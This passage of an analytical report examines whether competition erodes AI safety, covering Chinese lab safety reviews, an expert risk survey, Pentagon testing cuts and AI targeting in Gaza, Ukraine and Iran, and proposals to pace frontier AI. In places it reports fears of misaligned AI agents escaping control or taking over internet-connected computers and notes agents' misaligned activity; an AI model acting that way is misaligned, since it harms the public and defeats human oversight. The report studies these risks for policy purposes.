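- DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
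- Zhipu carried out security reviews and released GLM 5.3 in stages.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship and kept its more powerful version closed.

Thorbecke attributes the change to debates abroad and to growing pressure at home, where officials plan a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. A government policy document from September now lists loss of control among AI's risks. Both influences seem plausible. A commercial motive does too, since foreign companies may be more willing to build on a model that comes with an independent safety assessment. If so, competition for customers could be improving safety in China, at least where customers can tell which models are safer.

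Rushing a release is potentially more dangerous when a company publishes its model for download, because it cannot recall the copies that thousands of people may already have. OpenAI was able to withdraw a GPT-4o update that flattered users within days because the model ran on its own servers. Releasing a model in stages helps only if the developer can still stop after the first stage.

### What 272 experts thought

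Expert opinion is one way to estimate dangers that have no track record. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm expected by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The experts judged two scenarios, one in which organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks and one in which they take pragmatic and cost-effective measures.

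| | No further measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics, chance of catastrophe | 16.6% (95% interval 12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Dangerous capabilities, chance of catastrophe | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks, chance of catastrophe | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |

The experts gave competitive dynamics a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with the other two risks in the table and above the remaining 21. They thought that pragmatic measures would more than halve their chance of causing a catastrophe, a larger proportional drop than for the other two. But the survey did not define these measures, so the experts may have imagined different policies.

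The study cannot show that competition makes AI unsafe, because that was part of the definition given to the experts. They judged how bad it would be if developers or states raced in a way that increased the risk of their releasing unsafe systems, but did not test whether this happens.

The percentages are also unreliable. The 95% interval reflects variation among the participating experts, so it would not reveal a mistake they all shared. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, and people may choose a field because it worries them. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. When all the experts could choose three top concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics did not rank in the top five.

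The panel was also not independent of the earlier debate about AI races. The study's co-authors, many of whom served as experts, include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and The Anh Han, who had both published on the subject. Their experience is a good reason to have them on the panel, but their opinions don't independently confirm their earlier work. The survey shows that informed people take the danger seriously and think policy could reduce it, but its exact percentages should carry little weight.

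### What a causal test would need

To find out whether competition reduces safety, a researcher would have to estimate what the same company would have done without a rival. Comparing testing times in 2023 and 2025 is not enough, because automation, the number of releases and developers' experience all grew over those years along with competition.

Surprise launches by rivals would make a better test. If a competitor unexpectedly releases a better model after a company has planned the tests for its own, researchers could compare the plan with the tests the company completed, and then look at similar models that faced no such surprise. OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 is a good candidate, since GPT-5.2 came out less than two weeks later. Internal schedules could show whether testers lost any time.

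Harm would be a poor outcome to measure because serious incidents are rare. Suppose 5% of unhurried releases lead to one and hurrying doubles the rate to 10%. A researcher would need about 430 releases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The leading companies produce far fewer than that in a year. Measuring the quality of testing is more practical. If competition lowered it by 0.4 standard deviations, the effect Hill and Stein estimated for the quality of protein structures, about 100 releases of each kind would be enough. Near misses, such as a model reaching the internet without attacking anyone, would also provide more data than disasters.

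Much of the information needed to answer this question exists only inside the companies. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report on new frontier models when they release them. The reports can show which tests a company ran, but seldom which ones it planned and then abandoned. An independent investigator would need dated test plans, launch schedules, records of staff objections and the reasons managers gave for overruling them. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could collect these records if their agreements covered launch decisions as well as the models.

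## Has military rivalry led states to field AI too early?

Some armed forces already rely on AI to help choose targets, and there is fairly good evidence that they have sometimes checked its output poorly. The evidence that rivalry between great powers caused this is weaker, because the best-documented cases come from wars in which commanders wanted results within days. A military fields AI too early if it does so before completing the tests it normally considers necessary, or despite their results. A mistaken strike does not prove that a system was fielded too early, since even a well-tested weapon can kill the wrong people.

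### How armed forces test a weapon

Engineers first check whether a new weapon meets its technical specifications. Ordinary troops then use it in realistic conditions, often against people playing the enemy. This second stage, operational testing, is meant to find out whether the weapon will be useful in combat (Project On Government Oversight, *Fact Sheet*, 2025). American law generally forbids full-scale production of a major weapon until operational testing is complete. In 1983, Congress created an independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), so that the military branch that wants a weapon is not the only judge of it.

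AI systems that learn from examples are harder to test because their performance depends on how closely the battlefield resembles their training data. In 2021 a US Air Force general described an experimental program that looked for missiles in images. It did well with one sensor and viewing angle, but with another sensor looking almost straight down, it was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence.

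Weather can also make AI less accurate. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for finding targets, identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Newer versions may be much better, but testers would still have to check them in snow, smoke and dust, and against an enemy who is trying to fool them.

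Frequent updates add to the work of testing. To be 95% confident that a system makes a serious mistake less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 trials in a row without one. If the developer replaces the model every month, the tester has to run about 100 trials a day to finish before the next replacement, unless the results for the old model also apply to the new one.

Human supervision can catch some of the errors, but people tend to trust a machine that is usually right. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three people. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned in training to trust its software. The Patriot did not use machine learning, but the same trust could make human supervision of AI much less effective than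 intended.

### The cuts at the Pentagon's testing office

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff to 30. He also ended its contractor support within seven days. The office had 126 authorised civilian positions, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), but a table from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, adds up to 89. Staffing later rose to 45 positions.

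GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff had to cover more weapons, sometimes in fields they did not know, and told GAO that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years.

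Some of that fall had legitimate causes: some programmes had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office had decided that others no longer needed oversight. GAO found a higher risk of faulty weapons reaching troops, but no confirmed case.

The cuts may matter more for AI than for tanks or ships. Hegseth's reorganisation eliminated the directorate that handled emerging technologies, although a cyber testing unit recovered almost completely. New technology also often goes through the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route that lets programmes skip some of the usual steps. As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, and its staff worried that the armed services could use the route to avoid tests the law would otherwise require.

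It is harder to show that rivalry was the motive. In his memo, Hegseth cited efficiency and projected savings of $300 million a year. Six months later, when he announced a wider overhaul of weapons buying, he gave a reason closer to racing: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant accepting more risk while developing and buying weapons so that troops would face less in battle. That position is coherent, but it depends on finding the remaining faults before the weapons are used in battle, which is the job of the office he had cut.

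Testing can also be slow for avoidable reasons. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes another GAO review, which found that Pentagon policies did not fully follow leading practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. These two practices could make fielding both faster and safer, but having fewer testers does not make them easier to carry out.

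### "Speed wins"

Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 is much better evidence of a race. In it, he describes military AI as "a race for the foreseeable future" and tells the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He does not say how much misalignment would be acceptable.

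Hegseth gives several orders that put this into practice:

- Troops should have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.
- Officials should remove "blockers" to rapid fielding, a list that includes test and evaluation.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- Project leaders must report how quickly they deploy AI, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use it and its effect on missions.

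Hegseth does not order anyone to measure how often a system is wrong, though the figures on mission effects might reflect some failures. Classified annexes may contain more on safety.

The strategy's projects carry very different risks. One of its seven leading projects gives chatbots to three million military and civilian staff. Another develops AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. Both had six months to produce a first demonstration. A month of testing may be plenty for a program that summarises travel rules, but it is very little for one that helps choose bombing targets.

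The board cannot waive the operational tests that the law requires for major weapons. Its power matters most for software and small, fast programmes, where the law requires less testing and DOT&E often does not oversee it.

The department has also neglected its own rules for responsible AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that GAO found the division in charge had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 steps in its plan were incomplete. According to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), officials also told the auditors that AI weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the guidelines. The projects surveyed included target recognition.

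Haste explains only part of this. The council that coordinates the work stopped meeting in late 2024, more than a year before the strategy, and did not meet again until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other tasks, including guidance on generative AI. The pause seems to have come more from a small office having too much to do than from a decision to skip safety checks, though an organisation in a hurry may also be slow to staff such an office.

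### Directive 3000.09

Pentagon policy does not ban autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Developers must test a weapon realistically and test it again if machine learning changes how it operates. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding.

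The review has large gaps. Officials can waive it "in cases of urgent military need" (Human Rights Watch, 2023), and some defensive weapons are exempt. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that the review covers, or the definitions let developers avoid it.

On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered an update within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December no replacement appears to be public, so the 2023 version is the latest available guide to the rules. The department may still be arguing over the text, or it may have changed its practice without publishing anything.

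Trump's order, known as NSPM-11, sets safeguards as well as favouring speed. Agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), and the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that they must test it for security and reliability. An update could also fix a weakness in the directive. Under a narrow definition of a weapon system, software that only recommends targets can escape the senior review, even if the officer using it approves nearly every recommendation. CSIS argues that officials should treat the whole chain of software that finds and selects a target as a weapon system in its own right, because most of the important decisions may come before anyone launches a drone.

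The Pentagon's newest drone plans give it another reason to hurry. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. This deadline applies to a headquarters, so it does not force anyone to field an untested weapon. But a command created to deploy drones quickly may not be the best judge of whether they are ready.

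An earlier programme shows that political urgency does not always produce weapons. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme meant to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger forces. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) described immense technological and staffing challenges. The programme had delivered hundreds of systems by the deadline, according to press reports. Rivalry with China shaped the plan, but engineering and production limited what reached the troops.

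### Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI mostly helps attack drones cope with daily jamming. A pilot steers a small attack drone by radio, and Russian jamming often breaks the link in the last few hundred metres. Developers on both sides have therefore added software that keeps following a target the pilot has already chosen. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed for each hit falls from almost seven to between one and two.

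Those figures cover hits on the intended target, and there are hardly any public figures for hits on the wrong one. Software may lose track of a vehicle behind a tree and lock on to another, or follow a decoy. Since a person still picks the target in most of these attacks, the chance of hitting a civilian depends heavily on that choice and on how far the drone flies afterwards.

Ukraine's developers had reason to release software quickly regardless of any long-term contest for dominance, because a unit that waited a year for perfect guidance software would have lost drones and soldiers to jamming in the meantime. The war also provides quick, harsh testing, since soldiers stop using things that do not work. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukraine's security service had given up on Altius attack drones, made by the American company Anduril, after they crashed and missed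 their targets.

### Gaza

The most serious public allegations concern Israel. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported on a system called Lavender, citing six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender scored people in Gaza on how closely their data resembled those of known militants, and marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects in the first weeks of the war. Officers had checked a sample of its results and found about 90% of them correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

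Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said their superiors constantly pressed them for more targets. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It also said analysts examined each target independently. No outside investigator has been able to inspect the system or match its errors to particular deaths.

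If the officers' account is accurate, the main failure was in how people used the system. They knew its error rate was about 10% and accepted it. The officers also said that commanders had permitted strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians. Better software would not have changed that rule. The pressure came from the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. An international technology race may help explain why Israel had such a system ready, but not why officers approved names so quickly.

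### Iran

In 2026 American forces planning operations in Iran used Maven with Anthropic's Claude model to help select targets, according to press reports relayed by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Anthropic had argued that Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. Suggesting targets to an officer is different from autonomous warfare, but less so if the officer has no time to question the suggestions.

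Little is public about how often the software was wrong in Iran or how many of its suggestions officers rejected. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether AI caused a particular mistaken strike, or whether old intelligence or a human decision would have led to it anyway.

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to sort through drone video and had used it in earlier strikes, so the system itself was not new or rushed. Large language models were a more recent addition, and they fail in different ways, for example by writing a fluent summary of something that is not in the evidence. Years of experience with Maven's older parts are therefore little help in judging how reliable the language models are.

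Rivalry may have more influence on future military uses of AI. According to Sputnik's account of the same reports, revised American targeting doctrine keeps humans in charge of starting an action for now but foresees systems in which AI starts it under human control. The reasons given include the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI. The military's Joint Staff said the revision followed years of study.

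### China and Russia

China's military has not fought a major war since 1979, so combat would be a poor explanation for any haste in fielding AI. Most of the evidence about its military AI comes from journals, procurement notices and exhibitions. Reuters reported in 2025 that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI and could carry out support missions on its own. Such an announcement shows what a company wants to sell but does not establish that an army trusts the product.

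Chinese specialists have written quite openly about the difficulties. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2017 to 2022 for a 2024 report and found specialists worried about poor data, weak sensors and networks, inadequate testing, and whether commanders could trust AI at all. They probably had several motives, since describing an unsolved problem can also attract research money. The articles also predate today's best language models. Still, they are evidence against the idea that China's military is heedlessly putting AI into everything.

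Russia has fielded at least one unmanned weapon before it was ready. It sent the Uran-9, a small remote-controlled tank, to Syria in 2018. Russian military researchers later reported that operators had lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The defence ministry accepted it into service the following year anyway. The Uran-9 depended more on a radio link than on AI, so the case shows a willingness to tolerate unreliable machines rather than a failure of machine learning.

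In Ukraine, Russia has used drones with automatic target tracking. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that a newer model, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself using an American Nvidia chip. Ukraine examined captured drones, so its description of the parts is probably reliable. It is much less certain how often a V2U picks its own target and how often it picks the wrong one.

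Comparing countries would be misleading because so little information is public. American auditors publish the number of testers the Pentagon has lost, but nobody publishes such a figure for China or Russia. The United States may therefore look more reckless simply because more of its documents are public.

### When is waiting worse?

Defenders of fast fielding make two good arguments, that commanders avoid weapons they cannot rely on, as Ukraine's security service did with the Altius, and that delays also lead to deaths. In 2005 American Marines in Iraq urgently asked for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, but the Pentagon did not buy them in large numbers until 2007. It then ordered thousands before testing was finished. Some rolled over, occasionally killing the people inside, but the vehicles protected many more people.

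The first argument is strongest for weapons that fail visibly. Soldiers soon notice when a drone crashes, and they have good reason to complain. They have less reason to notice or care when a program sends missiles to the wrong house, because the harm falls on people who had no say, as it did with New York's lenient emissions tests.

Whether delay is worse than fielding a weapon early depends on how soon the weapon will be needed. Suppose a defence against drones would save ten soldiers a month in a current war, and three more months of testing have a 20% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise kill 50 people. Waiting would lose 30 lives and save ten on average, so the army should field the weapon now. In peacetime, with a 1% chance that war breaks out in those three months, waiting would lose at most 0.3 lives on average, but the flaw would remain in the weapon until somebody found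 it.

This is why Hegseth's instruction to weigh risks "as if we were at war" is a mistake for many peacetime projects. It makes sense for defences against drones that already threaten troops. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 2026 effort to shorten the approval process for counter-drone weapons. The same justification does not apply to a system meant for a possible war with China in several years.

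### Three military uses

| Use | Evidence of weak checks | Main source of pressure | Has rivalry led to fielding too early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting support | Fairly good for Gaza; indirect for the United States | The war in Gaza; both war and rivalry in American policy | Partly: misuse is likely in Gaza, but rivalry was not its main cause |
| Autonomous weapons | Limited, with almost no public error rates | Jamming in Ukraine; China in American plans | Not shown, though American policy makes it more likely |
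| Nuclear command | None public for AI | Short warning times and fear of a first strike | No evidence so far |

Targeting support deserves the most concern now because armies can adopt it as ordinary software and human approval makes it look safe. The risk from autonomous weapons depends largely on where militaries use them. Ships have long carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and a mistake is less likely over open sea than in a city. The case that states have fielded AI too early would become stronger if the Pentagon waived the senior review for a weapon with no urgent use, or if the new directive dropped the requirement to retest weapons after changes.

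Governments have been much more cautious about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. Russia has not joined that statement, and it inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system built to help surviving officers order a retaliatory launch if the leadership was dead. But Perimeter is a product of Cold War rivalry in the 1980s and apparently still depends on people, so it is not evidence that states have fielded AI too early.

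The Cold War shows what could go wrong. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, treated the alarm as false, partly because he did not yet trust the system. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered it. An officer who had seen the system work correctly for ten years might have believed the alarm. Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but AI could still mislead a president by distorting the warnings and intelligence behind that decision.

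## Could the rivals slow down together?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. IFP, an American think tank, later put the number of signatories at over 1,300. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wanted the option to slow down in case AI began to improve faster than people could understand or control it, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They doubted that any company or country would slow down alone, because each is under "intense competitive pressure" to keep going.

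The signatures are good evidence of the pressure because the signers work under it, but they gave up little by signing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. That could be useful because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, there is a range of risk in which firms hold back only if each expects the other to.

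### Amodei's plan

That September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for companies to slow down. His reasons were AI's growing contribution to AI research since about the summer and the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of AI agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about deception or cyberattacks from the weaker models of the time, but argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

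His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order. First, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators report incidents and check whether the company keeps its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

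The heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported the essay within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Only the first step has made much progress. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which publish independently, although OpenAI can ask them to delay (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

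In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers could block a model, and companies would have to accept embedded evaluators. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. States could pass stricter laws than this federal one, and complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

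### How much would a waiting period slow AI?

Amodei suggested that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may extend. During the wait, the company may still use the new model for safety and security research.

Research doesn't stop during the wait, because the company can keep using its previous model. The time lost therefore depends on how much the new model would have helped:

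delay = length of wait × (1 − old research speed / new research speed)

| Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the old speed | 2.3 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11.2 days | 72 days |

A waiting period therefore slows research little while each model is a modest improvement, and more if models begin to speed up research dramatically, which is when Amodei most wants a limit. But 14 days is very short even then. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that over six generations of models the wait would delay development by at most 84 days, assuming no progress happens during it. If each generation made research only 1.2 times as fast, the total delay would be 14 days.

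Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop even if its rivals don't. The usual reply is that a company that stops alone gives up its influence and remains exposed to everyone else's mistakes. That reply is weaker for a leading company, because if it stopped, the rivals that copy it would also slow down.

Anthropic's other, larger concession was to postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, though one morning's price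 is weak evidence.

### Antitrust law

Companies that agree to slow down together may break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States. Courts condemn some of these agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without asking whether they did any good. If OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models, a court might see that as limiting output. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

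Safety is a poor defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures, and the court replied that such arguments belonged before Congress. Judges have reason to be suspicious of agreements between rivals. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

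On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press. Their case looks difficult. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs have needed facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. The subscribers would also have to show that they paid more or got a worse product. But even a weak lawsuit can make a company's lawyers wary of meetings with rivals.

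Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that antitrust risk could deter cooperation even when it was clearly beneficial. The risk depends on the kind of cooperation. Sharing a method for detecting deceptive models is fairly safe, while agreeing on release dates is not. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Altman said safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

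Congress could avoid much of the antitrust problem by imposing the same delay on every company, because companies can obey a law without making an agreement with their rivals. Companies may also lobby together for such a law. Without it, the president could approve a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims.

### What could inspectors check?

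Governments can exempt themselves from antitrust law, but they cannot easily check whether other governments are keeping their promises. Past arms agreements show how much such checks matter. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, checking what came out, and inspectors from Moscow did the same in Utah. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme after signing it.

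AI is easier to inspect than biological weapons in one respect, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that few companies can make. But it is harder to inspect than missiles, because the finished model is a file.

| Rule | What inspectors could check | What a cheat could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on chips | Sales records, serial numbers, satellite images and electricity use | Smuggled chips, small or disguised sites |
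| Limit on training | Logs and saved copies of models from registered chips | Training on unregistered chips, or disguised as work for customers |
| Waiting period | Records of which models researchers use | A copy of the new model running elsewhere |
| Limit on research into better algorithms | Staff interviews and internal code, with the company's cooperation | Most of it, since ideas take up no space |

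Random checks would work well for registered chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later test whether the owner described the training truthfully. If a country secretly used 1% of its registered chips for forbidden training, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the misused chips, however many chips the country had.

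Unregistered chips are the bigger problem. A site with 29,000 H100 chips, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, would need about 41 megawatts, more power than 30,000 American homes use. A satellite could spot a building that uses that much power, but an analyst might mistake it for a factory. China would also have to declare its smuggled chips, and so admit to having them, before an agreement could cover them.

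Inspectors would also struggle to tell training from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, and the chips do much the same work as when it answers customers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a partial solution for American companies, which might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from that research. Auditors would not have to judge whether the research was really about safety, because companies would be reluctant to publish anything that helped their rivals.

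That would leave 5% for secret work on better models. Parrack's estimates imply that research speed grows with the square root of compute. If so, a company that now spends half its compute on such work would see its research slow to about a third of its present pace. Lifland and colleagues also suggest a temporary pause, a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research, and a cap on risk enforced by outside assessors. They think the United States could begin pacing its companies almost immediately. An international version would need more preparation. IFP recommends that Washington use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines and ways to verify them.

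### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Parrack argues that the United States has room to pace, which means running AI research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI. The argument rests mainly on the American lead in compute, but Parrack also thinks pacing might cause little delay. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and has told more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks and give companies time to protect their models from theft.

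Parrack considers three objections, and the estimates can be used to test each of them.

**China might pool its compute while American companies could not.** With a 3.5-fold compute gap between the leading American and Chinese laboratories, China as a whole has more compute than the American laboratory if its own leading laboratory has less than about 29% of the country's total (1/3.5). If that share were 20%, a fully pooled Chinese project would have 1.4 times the American laboratory's compute and might do research about 20% faster, but China would have to take chips away from every other user. American companies could respond by pooling their own compute, but they might need antitrust relief first.

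**Export controls might fail.** This objection is more serious. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold in a year, about as fast as sales are growing, and China bought half the new ones. Ignoring other countries, the American lead would fall from 9:1 to about 2:1. China is unlikely to buy that many, but new chips could quickly outweigh the existing stock. Pacing is an acceptable risk only if Washington keeps the controls in place.

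**The United States might lose its lead by accident.** If an American laboratory fell three months behind a Chinese developer but could do research 1.9 times as fast, it would catch up in a little over three months. However, Parrack's figure of 1.9 assumes equally capable models, and the American laboratory would have weaker AI to help it. It might also be late to notice that it had fallen behind, because the Chinese developer could keep its best model secret.

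Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The American lead would still shrink, but more gradually. Suppose a Chinese developer, six months behind, gets 40% of its progress from copying. If American companies halved their speed, the Chinese developer would slow by only 20% and catch up in 20 months. If none of its progress came from copying, it would keep its full speed and catch up in 12.

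Opponents of pacing can also argue that running more copies of a model does not always make up for lower quality. On the Zero Energy network, for example, nine copies of GPT-5.6 Sol might not have matched one copy of GPT-6 Astra. If China had the better model, America's extra chips might help little in a cyber conflict. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

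These arguments support a modest slowdown better than a long one. A leader six months ahead can give up a few weeks, as Anthropic is doing, with little risk from China. A slowdown of a year or more would probably require China to slow down too.

### Bargaining with Beijing

*AI 2040*, an earlier plan from the AI Futures Project, puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation. Lifland and colleagues now think it may be better to start with domestic rules and then extend them abroad. China needs a reason to join under either approach.

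In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to win a mutual deal. The obvious way to throttle China's progress is to restrict its access to chips. Under that threat, Beijing would have to choose between slowing down alongside the United States and being held back anyway.

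A threat like this works only if China believes that Washington will carry it out, and that Washington will stop if China agrees. The restrictions of November 2026 make the threat more believable. But China has reason to doubt that Washington would stop, because American chip policy has changed several times in two years. Relief may also be becoming worth less to China. Bessent says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it is trying to build its own industry.

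Pacing can look to Beijing like a Cold War tactic, in which the leader asks everyone to slow down while it is ahead. American proposals give some grounds for that suspicion, and China could reasonably ask what it would gain from slowing down. Amodei wants Washington to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he supports three bills to tighten them. Anthropic has separately argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

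China might agree to slow down for safety, since an AI system that escaped human control could harm it wherever the system was built. But China could get much of that benefit if the Americans alone slowed down. A deal would probably have to offer it something more, such as access to better chips under inspection, which is what supporters of export controls least want to give.

### What governments have agreed

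Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026 and agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's State Council called it AI in its own announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

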